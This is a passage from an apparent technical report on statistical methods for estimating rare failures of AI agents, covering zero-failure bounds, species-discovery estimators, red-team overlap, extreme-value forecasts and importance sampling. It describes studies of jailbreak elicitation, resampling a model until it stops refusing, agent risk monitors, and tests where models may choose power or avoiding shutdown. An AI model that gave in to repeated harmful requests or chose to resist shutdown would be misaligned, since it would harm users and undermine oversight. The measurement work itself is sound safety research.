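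The hard part is finding 1.4 million independent, realistic scenarios and a grader that detects the failures. A grader that misses half of all failures doubles the upper limit on the failure rate. If it never detects one kind of failure, no number of clean runs can show how rare that kind is. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which revisits their earlier paper, point out that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the test software and the grading matter more. They also say they never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because that limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget.

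### How earlier evidence can reduce testing

The company may have other evidence about the agent, such as the record of a similar system or an analysis of the payment tool's code. A standard Bayesian calculation can use this evidence only as part of a complete prior. When a test produces no failures, the result of the calculation depends heavily on the details of that prior, most of which nobody knows.

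Conservative Bayesian inference does not require the assessor to invent these details. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence can support, then uses whichever prior leads to the least favourable conclusion among all those that fit these beliefs (*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, 2020).

Suppose the company can justify a probability θ (theta) that its agent fails at most once in 10,000 runs, and wants to be 95% confident that it fails at most once in 1,000. The least favourable prior places all of θ at exactly 1 in 10,000. It places the rest just above 1 in 1,000, because an agent that only narrowly misses the requirement has the best chance of passing the test anyway. After n clean runs,

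confidence = θ × 0.9999^n ÷ (θ × 0.9999^n + (1 − θ) × 0.999^n)

| Justified prior belief (θ) | Clean runs needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |

The zero-failure formula requires 2,995 runs for the same failure rate, although its 95% means something different. Strong earlier evidence can therefore replace most of the testing, but a 50% belief doesn't reduce it at all. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* similarly concludes that the method could make the required testing of self-driving cars feasible if confidence is already fairly high. A figure like 90% is hard to justify for an agent when few similar agents have a long record.

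The method can also allow for doubts about whether the tests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) works out the least favourable beliefs in that case: dependence between tests makes a clean result likely if the system is too unreliable, and unlikely if it is reliable enough.

### From one step to a whole run

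The calculations so far treat a run as a single trial, but an agent has many opportunities to fail within a run. The risk grows with the number of steps, just as an attacker's chance of success grows with the number of tries. If each of L steps fails independently with probability q, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − q)^L. At a failure rate of 0.1% per step, a 200-step run has an 18% chance of at least one failure. To bring that chance below 1%, the rate per step has to fall to about 1 in 20,000.

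Real steps are not equally risky or independent. Searching a mailbox can't misdirect a payment, so most of the risk is in a few steps. One mistake can cause another, as in Run B, where the agent found the old account number at step 3 and paid that account at step 4. But an agent sometimes notices a mistake and corrects it before any harm is done.

If failures at different steps are not independent, the true share of runs with a failure can be much lower than 18%, but not much higher. A rate of 0.1% over 200 steps means an average of 0.2 failed steps per run. If failed steps come in groups of ten within a run, only 2% of runs contain a failure. If no run contains more than one failed step, 20% of runs contain a failure, which is the maximum. The 18% figure is close to this maximum, provided that 0.1% is the right average for runs of that length. A rate measured on short runs may be too low,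 since long conversations can make agents easier to attack.

### A model of how risk builds up

A Markov chain is a model in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) uses one to follow how risk changes during a run. It tracks the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its actions are reversible. Twelve rules convert this information into one of five risk levels. Under these rules, for example, an agent that reads sensitive customer records and then emails someone outside the company has committed a violation, even if each step looked harmless.

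Dhodapkar and Pishori collected 357 runs of a Claude Sonnet agent on 40 simulated tasks. They used 285 of them to estimate how likely an agent at each level is to be at each of the others one step later:

| Current level | Safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 32% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Mild | 0% | 74% | 13% | under 1% | 13% |
| Elevated | 0% | 0% | 81% | 12% | 7% |
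| Critical | 0% | 0% | 0% | 93% | 7% |

Applying the table repeatedly gives an agent at the mild level a 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps, compared with 29.5% for an agent at the critical level. The mild level has the higher risk because the table combines different kinds of task. Communication tasks account for a disproportionate share of the mild states, and all 100 runs of those tasks ended in a violation. So did 80 of 100 data handling runs, but only 4 of 90 system administration runs and 2 of 67 debugging runs.

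The high rates may partly reflect the rules. The software that assigns the levels can detect that the agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not whether the agent removed that data first. The paper also finds that every agent eventually commits a violation if left running without supervision. In the model, this follows because risk never falls and every level has some path to a violation. Real agents stop when they finish, after about eight steps on average in these runs.

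Dhodapkar and Pishori also built a monitor that intervenes when the predicted risk is too high. In 72 test runs, it detected 94.7% of the violations, an average of 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms in 11.8% of the safe runs. However, a rule based only on the type of task would have done about as well. Flagging every communication and data-handling run from the start would have caught 180 of the 186 violations in the full data (96.8%), with false alarms in 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7%).

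The data also conflict with the Markov assumption. The current risk level alone predicted the next one with 75.3% accuracy. Adding the previous level raised accuracy to 81.6%, and adding the one before that raised it to 83.6%. The agent's earlier behavior therefore matters even when its current risk level is known. A model like this is still more realistic than a single failure rate for every step, but its probabilities are specific to these tasks and rules.

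### Passing once and passing every time

Developers summarise repeated runs with two measures that look alike. If an agent passes a task with probability p on each independent attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes

pass^k = p^k, the chance that all k attempts pass

For an agent that passes 90% of the time, pass@8 is 99.999999% and pass^8 is 43%. Pass@k suits work such as programming, where someone can test several attempts and keep one that works. The office agent can't take back a payment and try again, so pass^k is more relevant to it.

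For a whole benchmark, the evaluator has to calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results. An agent that passes every task 90% of the time has a pass^8 of 43%. An agent that always passes 90% of the tasks and always fails the rest has a pass^8 of 90%, even though its average score is the same. Its pass@8 is also 90%, because repeating a task never changes the result.

The difference between the share of problems passed at least once and the share passed every time shows how much results vary between runs. In the programming tests by Zhou, Wen and colleagues, this difference was 20.3 percentage points over five runs, because models had mixed results on 20.3% of the problems.

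Mustahsan and colleagues tested agents that could search the web and ran most of them 64 times on each question. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that may require several tools, the correlation between runs of the same question ranged from 0.304 to 0.774. The lowest correlation came from GPT-4o on the hardest questions, which it answered correctly 6.6% of the time. GPT-5, which is also an old model now, answered them correctly 44.2% of the time, with a correlation of 0.629.

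They recommend reporting this correlation as a measure of consistency, but it also depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. An agent that passes every task 99% of the time has a correlation of zero, although its results hardly vary. Pass^k is easier to interpret for a company that wants to know whether its agent will behave the same way tomorrow.

Safety tests also give different results from run to run. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran a small Llama model 20 times on each prompt, with different random seeds and temperatures, to see whether it would refuse. A single run matched the majority result for 92.5% of the prompts, and the majority of three runs matched it for 95%. But a model can have a serious weakness even when the majority result is a refusal. If it refuses a harmful request in 17 of 20 runs, someone who can ask 20 times has about a 96% chance of getting it to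 comply.

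## How can the chance of a kind of failure nobody has seen be estimated?

The zero-failure bound gives an upper limit on how often an agent fails, but it doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. A company that has already recorded several kinds can use its records to help estimate how likely the agent is to fail in a new way. If most kinds have appeared only once, there are probably others that haven't appeared yet, but if every kind has appeared dozens of times, probably few remain.

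Ecologists reason the same way when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they have caught. For the office agent, each run is like a caught animal, and each kind of failure is like a species. Runs without a failure all count as one very common species.

### The Good-Turing estimate

The discovery probability is the probability that the next test run shows a kind of failure not seen before. The standard estimate is

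discovery probability ≈ f₁ ÷ n

where n is the number of runs and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. To see why, pick one of the n runs at random and ask whether it shows a kind that appears in none of the others. It does if its kind was seen exactly once, which is true of f₁ of the n runs.

The algebra gives the same answer. Suppose that kind i occurs with probability pᵢ on each run, independently of the other runs.

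1. The chance that kind i is still unseen after n runs is (1 − pᵢ)^n. The probability that the next run shows an unseen kind is therefore, on average, the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^n over all kinds.
2. The chance that kind i appears exactly once in n + 1 runs is (n + 1)pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^n.
3. Adding these chances gives the expected number of kinds seen once in n + 1 runs. Dividing by n + 1 gives the sum in step 1.

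The estimate is therefore correct on average, apart from a difference of one run, and it needs no assumption about how many kinds exist or how common they are. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (Chang, Grabchak and Zhang, 2025), Alan Turing devised the estimate while working on the Enigma code. His colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953 but later forgot how Turing had justified it.

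Suppose the company runs the invoice agent 2,000 times and sees six kinds of failure once, three kinds twice and a few others more often. The chance that the next run produces a new kind of failure is about 6 ÷ 2,000, or 0.3%. This figure is rough because there are so few rare failures. One formula that Chang and colleagues tested gives a 95% interval from 0 to 0.64%, and another gives 0.11% to 0.65%.

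If the company had seen no kind of failure exactly once, the estimate would be zero, which is too optimistic. The second formula would still give an upper limit. In its one-sided form, that limit is about 3 ÷ n, the same as the rule of three.

### How many kinds are left?

The statistician Anne Chao published a lower bound on the number of unseen kinds in 1984:

unseen kinds ≥ f₁² ÷ (2f₂)

where f₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. For the invoice agent this is 36 ÷ 6, so at least about six kinds remain.

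The formula is easiest to derive when all the kinds are equally rare. If each is expected to appear λ (lambda) times in the n runs, and f₀ kinds have not appeared, then f₁ is about λf₀ and f₂ is about λ²f₀ ÷ 2, so f₁² ÷ (2f₂) is about f₀. If some kinds are rarer than others, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality shows that the expected number of unseen kinds is larger than the formula gives. This bound applies to averages, so the estimate from a particular sample can still be too high.

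The true number of unseen kinds may be far above the bound. Suppose the agent had another thousand kinds of failure, each with a one in 10 million chance per run. The chance that 2,000 runs would show none of them is 82%, so the data can't rule them out. But together they would add only 0.01 percentage points to the discovery probability. The company can therefore estimate the chance of a new kind much better than the number of new kinds.

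The same counts give a forecast. With f₀ set to Chao's figure of six,

new kinds in m more runs ≈ f₀ × (1 − (1 − f₁ ÷ (nf₀ + f₁))^m)

Another 2,000 runs should reveal about 3.8 new kinds of failure, after which the chance that the next run reveals another new kind would be about 0.11%. If many more than six kinds remain unseen, the forecast rises towards six.

### What fuzzing shows about the method

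Fuzzing tests a program by running it on a huge number of automatically generated inputs. In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme (2018) describes meeting a company whose fuzzer helps to certify medical devices. The certification scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough, so individual security researchers decided from experience when to stop.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) proposed treating software testing as the discovery of species, to give such decisions a statistical basis. In one example, AFL, a popular fuzzer, tested an image-processing library for a week. Each route an input took through the program counted as a species.

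| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated discovery probability | 7 in a million | 8 in 10 million |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Estimated share of paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

The discovery probability had fallen about ninefold, but someone who looked only at the time since the last new path would have thought discoveries were speeding up. A manager who judges a red team by how recently it found something can make the same mistake.

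Estimates of the total number of paths were less steady. The 12-hour figures imply about 6,370 paths and the 24-hour figures about 5,200. By the end of the week AFL had found 5,392, more than the 24-hour estimate, and the estimated total was 5,408.

No input crashed the program. Böhme counts a crash on a given path as a separate species from a normal run on that path, so any crash would belong to an undiscovered species. The probability that the next input causes a crash therefore can't exceed the probability that it belongs to an undiscovered species, which was about 8 in 10 million after a day.

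This bound applies only to inputs that the same fuzzer would generate and errors that the detection software recognises. The discovery probability is also an estimate. The zero-failure formula would give a smaller bound from the same failure-free record, about 2.4 in 100 million. Counting paths is still useful because it shows how much of the program's behaviour the fuzzer has yet to reach.

### When the tester learns from each result

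Both formulas assume that the chance of each kind stays the same throughout testing. But AFL keeps any input that reaches a new path and generates further inputs from it, so the chance of reaching a particular error can rise over time. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this adaptive bias and finds that the standard estimates substantially understate the risk. An engineer who stops testing once the estimate looks acceptable might have needed to test for orders of magnitude longer to reach that level of risk.

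They proposed two kinds of correction. The first, called Reset, counts only the species seen once since the fuzzer last added an input to its collection. The second, Mean Local, makes a separate estimate for each input in the collection and averages the estimates, weighting each according to how often the fuzzer uses that input.

*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) tested both on eight programs. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, Reset was too low by a factor of about 2,600 and Mean Local too high by a factor of about 70. The paper's own version of Mean Local was too high by a factor of about 33. Overestimating the risk wastes testing time, which is better than stopping too early, but none of these corrections is precise.

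Their version also allows for one run revealing several new things at once. After a day of fuzzing a font library with the adaptive features switched off, 425 parts of the program had each run only once, but all within 59 runs. In the next equally long series, 58 runs reached something new, so the number of runs containing a rare event predicted this much better than the number of rare events did. If the invoice agent's six one-off failures all happened in four runs, the chance that the next run shows anything new is about 4 ÷ 2,000, or 0.2%.

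Small counts remain unreliable even with this correction. For another library, the count after six hours suggested that nine runs in the next series would show something new, but only one did.

Estimates of how many parts of a program can be reached also tend to be too low when the fuzzer is adaptive. One proposed remedy is to delay the estimate until the number of parts seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage et al., 2026) sets out a plan to test this on artificial programs whose true totals are known.

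Red teams adapt even more freely than fuzzers. A team that keeps repeating a successful attack adds to n without adding new kinds of failure, so f₁ ÷ n falls. The low figure may be accurate for the team's next attempt, but it doesn't estimate the chance that someone with a different idea will find a new kind of failure. A generator such as SIRAJ, which tries to make each case different from the last, can produce more one-off failures than ordinary sampling would, so the estimate may be too high for ordinary use.

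### Comparing two red teams

The overlap between two red teams' findings gives another estimate of what both teams missed. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch is already marked.

Suppose one red team finds 40 faults in the office agent and another finds 30, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it found the same share of all the faults, its 30 faults are 30% of the total:

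total faults ≈ 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different faults, so about 42 remain unseen. A standard approximation gives a wide 95% interval of roughly 65 to 130 faults in all, or about 7 to 70 unseen.

The calculation assumes that a fault one team found is no more likely than any other to be found by the second team. This is rarely true, because some faults are more obvious than others and red teams often learn the same techniques. Suppose the agent really has 300 faults, 70 obvious and 230 obscure:

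| | Obvious faults | Obscure faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the agent | 70 | 230 | 300 |
| Found by the first team | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Found by the second team | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Expected overlap | 12 | 0.1 | 12.1 |

The teams would report almost the same figures as before, and the formula would again give about 100 faults, only a third of the true number. The shared preference for obvious faults makes the overlap large, which looks like evidence that few faults are left. Two automated red teams built on the same model could easily have this problem. If neither team can find a certain kind of fault, comparing their findings will not reveal it.

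The formula gives too high an estimate instead if the company divides the work. When one team attacks through email and the other through the supplier records, they may find only two of the same faults, and the formula would then give 600. The teams therefore need to search the same system independently, preferably with different methods.

### What counts as one kind of failure?

A biologist can usually tell whether two beetles belong to the same species, but there is no natural boundary between kinds of agent failure. Taking an old account number from an email and taking one from a spreadsheet could be one kind or two. The choice has a large effect on the estimates for the invoice agent:

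| How the company groups the same failures | Seen once | Seen twice | Discovery probability | Minimum unseen kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first recorded | 6 | 3 | 0.3% | 6 |
| Three one-off failures merged into one kind, "used an old account number" | 3 | 3 | 0.15% | 1.5 |
| Two of the kinds seen twice split into two kinds each | 10 | 1 | 0.5% | 50 |

The way failures are grouped changes the discovery probability by a factor of about three and the minimum number of unseen kinds by a factor of more than 30. The company should therefore decide how to group failures before it sees the results. A useful rule would be to count two failures as the same kind if the same repair would prevent both.

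Labelling many runs consistently is also hard. *OmicsBench* (2026), a benchmark of biology research tasks, used a language model to sort agents' failures into 13 types. Repeated passes by the same model had an agreement score (Cohen's kappa) of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026), labels assigned by fixed rules matched the majority label from three language models in 77% of comparable cases. Labelling errors matter more here than in an ordinary tally, because each common failure mislabelled as a new kind adds one to f₁. Two such mistakes would raise the invoice agent's discovery probability from 0.3% to 0.4%.

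With a fixed list of failure types, any unexpected failure has to go under an existing heading or be left out. *OmicsBench* used such a list but also grouped descriptions of failures by similarity to find types the list had missed. This is closer to what the species method needs, although the types found then depend on how finely the grouping software divides the descriptions.

### Which runs, and which agent?

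The 0.3% applies to the next run drawn in the same way as the first 2,000. If those runs came from invented invoices in which no supplier ever changed banks, the estimate leaves out Run B. Böhme makes the same point about fuzzers with an example from ecology, where a net may miss species smaller than its mesh. The estimate also leaves out any kind of failure that the grader can't recognise.

Repeating tasks can also make the estimate much too low. Suppose the 2,000 runs were 200 tasks run ten times each. A failure that happens on every run of just one task would appear ten times, so it wouldn't count towards f₁ even though only one task revealed it. Counting tasks instead of runs is safer. If six kinds of failure each appeared in only one of the 200 tasks, the chance that a new task reveals a new kind is about 3%, ten times the original estimate.

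The agent also has to stay the same while the company counts failures. If developers repair each failure as soon as it appears, no kind appears twice. Chao's formula then divides by zero, and f₁ ÷ n includes failures that the repaired agent may no longer have. The company should finish a series of runs before repairing anything, then start a new count for the repaired version.

An agent with a memory can change even if nobody repairs it, because what it stores in one run may affect the next. Böhme recommends restoring the program and its surroundings to the same state before each test. Runs can still vary randomly, as long as the probabilities stay the same. A company can restore a mailbox and clear an agent's memory, but it can't stop an outside provider from changing the model.

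### Has anyone tested this on agents?

Nobody appears to have validated the Good-Turing or Chao estimates on the failures of language model agents. The evidence from fuzzing is encouraging when the inputs come from a fixed distribution, but software can't identify kinds of agent failure automatically, as it can paths through a program.

In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) propose a measure for machine learning in general. Blind-spot mass is the probability that a system in use will meet a situation that appears fewer than a chosen number of times in its data. With a threshold of five, they report a blind-spot mass of about 95% for both movement data from wearable sensors and diagnoses from 275 hospital admissions. They interpret the match as evidence of a general problem with rare situations.

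The match is weak evidence, because the result depends on how finely the researchers divide the data. They divided the movement data especially finely, and 275 admissions spread over many diagnoses will leave most diagnoses with few cases. The calculation also used each situation's share of the sample as its probability, which gives unseen situations a probability of zero. The 95% is therefore the share of the existing data that falls in thinly covered situations, and doesn't include a Good-Turing estimate of what is missing. It also isn't a failure rate, since a model may handle a rare situation well.

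The company could still use the idea when planning its tests. It could sort past payments by country, currency and whether the supplier had recently changed banks, then check what share fall into groups with fewer than five tests.

Researchers have applied Good-Turing methods to language models, but for other purposes. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the idea to explain false statements. They expect that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has had only its initial training will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. *Forking* (2026) used counts from training text to estimate how often a passage would continue in a way not seen before. The estimates followed the pattern in the data closely but were too low.

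Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, estimated how many theorems and diseases models know, including ones they had not yet named. They asked each model for examples thousands of times, then forecast how many different ones would appear in 100 times as many answers. For one Mistral model, they estimated 1,723 diseases of particular parts of the body but only 1,276 diseases of all kinds. The first group is part of the second, so at least one estimate is wrong. Böhme notes that ecologists normally extrapolate only to about twice the sample size, and this result is a good reason to be as cautious with agents.

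The company could test the method on its own agent, using the approach that Lee and Böhme used for fuzzing. It would run one fixed version 4,000 times on tasks drawn in the same way, then use the first 2,000 runs to estimate how many new kinds of failure will appear in the rest. Whoever sorts the failures shouldn't know which half each came from. In the worked example, about four to six new kinds should appear in the second half. If 20 appear, the company has good reason to distrust the 0.3% estimate.

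## How can the rate of a very rare failure be measured?

A company can often name the failure it fears most. For the office agent, this might be a payment to an account that isn't in the supplier record. If that happens once in a million payments, a company that makes 24,000 payments a year would see it about once every 42 years on average. But a developer that sells the same agent to 10,000 such companies should expect about 240 cases a year.

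Measuring such a rate by counting failures takes an enormous number of runs. If each of n independent runs fails with a small probability p, the expected number of failures is np, and the actual number typically differs from it by about √(np). So

relative error ≈ √(np) ÷ np = 1 ÷ √(np)

Reducing the error to 10% takes about 100 observed failures (np = 100). At a rate of one in a million, that requires 100 million runs, or 190 years at one run per minute. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate that a rate of one in a billion would require about 100 billion runs.

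Two main methods can estimate the rate with fewer runs. Extrapolation measures how close many requests come to producing the failure, then forecasts how close the worst request in a larger set will come. Importance sampling makes the failure common in an altered copy of the model, then corrects the count for the alteration. Both require someone to define the failure in advance, so neither can measure the chance of a kind of failure nobody has thought of.

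### Forecasting from the most dangerous requests

The elicitation probability of an input is the probability that the model produces a specified behaviour when sampled once on that input. If one request has an elicitation probability of one in a thousand and another has one in a billion, the model will almost certainly pass a single test on each, although the first request is far more dangerous. A tester who knows these probabilities therefore learns something even from requests that produce no failures in the test.

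Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use them to make forecasts as follows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of m requests.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, calculate the share of the m requests that score at least as high. The logarithm of this share should fall roughly in a straight line as the score rises, so fit a line to the ten points.
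4. Extend the line to a share of 1 in n, where n is the number of requests expected in use. Read off the score and convert it back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three types of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of values above a high threshold falls nearly linearly as the threshold rises. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect this type for their scores, but the main evidence is that the forecasts are often accurate.

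Suppose the company measures 1,000 payment requests and fits the line. On that line, 1 request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. The score rises by 0.29 between these two points, so it should rise by another 0.29 with each further factor of ten:

| Share of requests at or above this level | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (fitted) | −2.22 | 0.01% |
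| 1 in 1,000 (fitted) | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.65 | 0.56% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −1.36 | 2.1% |

Running each of the 1,000 requests once would almost certainly show no failure, yet the worst of 100,000 requests is forecast to fail about one time in 50.

Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts mainly on misuse. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each of 19 pieces of dangerous chemical or biological information. For each request, they calculated the probability that a Claude model, now an old one, would answer with a particular harmful sentence. They did this without sampling, by multiplying the model's probabilities for each successive token (a word or piece of a word) in the sentence.

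Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 requests, based on a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes tested, some as small as 100 requests, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error, calculated on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates. The method underestimated the worst request's elicitation probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The bell curve depends mostly on typical requests, which are a poor guide to the most dangerous ones.

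The method also gave useful forecasts for choices closer to those an agent makes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions in which one option would, for example, increase its own power or keep it from being shut down. The system prompt varied across 100,000 versions, which set the model up as an assistant for sales, medicine and other fields. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 0.05 on average. In the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the small sample had made the bad choice more likely than not, it was off by 0.14. A model's choice between two written options may differ from what it would do with real tools.

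Even if each request is unlikely to cause a failure, the risk adds up over many requests, just as it does over many tries. If 100,000 requests each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk, and their forecasts from 1,000 requests were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

Their largest forecasts covered a thousand times as many requests as the sample, and the requests always came from the same source. The forecasts also depend on just ten scores. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* finds that the method typically overestimates risk, which is the safer error. But it can underestimate risk if the sample misses a rare type of request that often causes failures.

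The office agent could easily have this problem. Suppose one request in 5,000 concerns a supplier that has just left its parent company, and the agent pays the wrong account in half of those cases. A sample of 1,000 requests has an 82% chance of containing no such request, and the line fitted to the other requests would not show the danger. In 100,000 requests, the agent would receive about 20 requests of this kind and make about 10 wrong payments.

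Elicitation probabilities can also be hard to measure. A wrong payment can happen through many chains, so the company can't calculate its probability from one fixed sentence. To count any answer with useful harmful content, Jones and colleagues had to sample each request 100 or 500 times and look for a keyword. Five hundred samples are too few to estimate an elicitation probability of one in a million.

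### Making the failure common and correcting for it

Importance sampling can measure a very small elicitation probability for a single request. Let p(y) be the probability that the original model produces output y, and q(y) the probability that an altered model does.

1. The failure rate is the sum of p(y) over every output y that counts as a failure.
2. Multiplying and dividing by q(y) doesn't change the sum, so the rate is also the sum of q(y) × p(y)/q(y) over the same outputs.
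3. This is the average value of p(y)/q(y) when y comes from the altered model, counting every output that isn't a failure as zero.

The tester therefore runs the altered model N times and calculates

estimated failure rate = (1 ÷ N) × the sum of p(y)/q(y) over the runs that failed

The ratio p(y)/q(y) is the weight of a run. The estimate is correct on average as long as the altered model can produce every failure that the original can.

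Suppose the original model fails once in a million runs, the altered one fails 10% of the time, and the alteration made every failing output exactly 100,000 times more likely. Each failure then has a weight of 1/100,000. In 900 runs the tester should see about 90 failures, which gives an estimate of 90 ÷ 900 ÷ 100,000, or one in a million. The relative error is √(0.9 ÷ (0.1 × 900)), or 10%. Getting the same precision from the original model would take 100 million runs.

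The reduction in runs can disappear if the weights are uneven. Suppose the original agent takes an old account number from an email once in 2 million runs and from a spreadsheet equally often. The altered agent makes the email mistake 10% of the time but the spreadsheet mistake only once in 100,000 runs. More than 99% of the time, a set of 900 runs will contain no spreadsheet mistake, and the estimate will be about half the true rate. If a spreadsheet mistake occurs, its weight is so large that the estimate jumps to about 56 times the true rate.

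The estimate is still correct on average, but reducing its error to 10% would take about 2.5 million runs. A tester who sees only email mistakes also gets no warning, because those mistakes all have the same weight.

Long outputs tend to make the weights more uneven. The weight of an output is the product of a ratio for every token in it, so small differences multiply. Suppose the altered model again fails 10% of the time, and the ratio at each token varies by about 5% among the failing runs. If these variations are independent and their logarithms follow a bell curve:

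| Tokens in the run | Typical variation in the weight | Runs needed for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | A factor of 1.6 | About 1,200 |
| 1,000 | A factor of 4.9 | About 12,000 |
| 10,000 | A factor of 150 | About 72 trillion |

Beyond about 4,600 tokens, counting failures in the original model would take fewer runs than using the altered model. An agent can easily write that much in one task, so a practical method has to control how far the altered model departs from the original.

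### Four ways to use a model's probabilities

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model by activation steering. They average the model's internal activations separately over examples of harmful and safe behaviour, then add the difference between the two averages to the activations as the model writes. To keep the weights from becoming too uneven, they blend the altered model's token probabilities with the original's, and they can switch back to the original model partway through an answer. Each token after the switch has a ratio of 1, so it doesn't make the weights more uneven.

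Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions when it always chose the most likely next token, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when 10,000 answers were sampled for each question. Importance sampling matched the rates from such large samples with 10 to 20 times fewer runs, and it could estimate rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 runs. However, at that rate, a reference sample of 10,000 answers contains only about one harmful answer, so the match is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate for the rarest failures.

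The estimates also varied greatly with the wording of the question. The model Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia, but the estimate was 19% for the worst of 25 rewordings, none of which was a deliberate attack. A precise estimate for one wording can therefore be nearly useless for predicting the failure rate for another.

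Yang and colleagues instead produce the altered model by training a copy of the original to make the failure more likely, with a penalty that keeps the copy close to the original. The training doesn't need examples of the failure, but it needs a related quantity that the model can learn to increase gradually. For an agent that might delete important data, this could be the probability of writing a delete command. If the quantity leaves out one way of failing, the altered model may rarely fail that way, as with the spreadsheet mistake.

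They tested the method on 319 events, with probabilities down to one in a billion. Most of the events were a certain word appearing in an output of up to 50 tokens. Such an event is far from a real safety failure, but its true rate can be calculated precisely. Every ordinary output gives the word's probability at each step, even if the word never appears, and these probabilities add up to an estimate of the rate.

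Even counting training, the method was more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for words that appear in between one in 10 million and one in 100 million outputs of GPT-2 Small, an early model with about 120 million parameters. With 50-token outputs, it took about 1,100 runs to get 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true rate, compared with 92 million runs with plain sampling. The method also worked on Gemma-2, which has about 2.6 billion parameters, though it generally saved fewer runs.

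The efficiency gains were much smaller for more complicated events. The best result was 35 times as efficient as plain sampling for three words in a given order, and 11 times as efficient for three words in any order. For the most common of the ordered events, which happened about once in 400 outputs, the method took roughly 60 times as much computation with training included. A dangerous sequence of tool calls is probably more like these events than like a single word.

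Other methods sample every token from the original model. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) explores rare outputs with a Markov chain, using a score to steer it towards the event. When Yang and colleagues tried this method on their own events, they found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate many outputs at once, pausing at intervals to copy the partial outputs that seem to be heading towards the failure and drop some of the others. If an output with a weight of 0.01 becomes four copies, each gets 0.0025, so the total probability doesn't change. The estimated failure rate is correct on average however they choose which outputs to copy, but a poor choice makes it less precise.

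In a test on a small story-writing model that produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 outputs, the best versions of the new method were about twice as efficient as plain sampling, but one version was less than half as efficient. Testers can also reuse the samples if they later widen the definition of failure, as a company might if it decided to count duplicate payments. When the test's definition was widened, reused samples from Angell and colleagues' method gave less than half the true rate, while all four versions of the new method were within 15% of it.

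Developers who train a model to avoid a failure can alter it in another way. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (October 2026), Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz compared a model's token probabilities before and after such training. They then reversed the change and continued past the original probabilities until the failure was common. In one example, the training taught Qwen3-8B to write password-comparison code that doesn't leak information through timing, and reversing the change brought back the insecure code.

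Their method, ALE, then examines 1,024 outputs at a single level of amplification and calculates how quickly the probability of each failing output rises with amplification. The average over the failing outputs gives the slope of a line for the logarithm of the failure rate, and ALE extends this line back to the trained model to estimate its failure rate. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri had earlier fitted such a line through failure rates measured at several levels of amplification.

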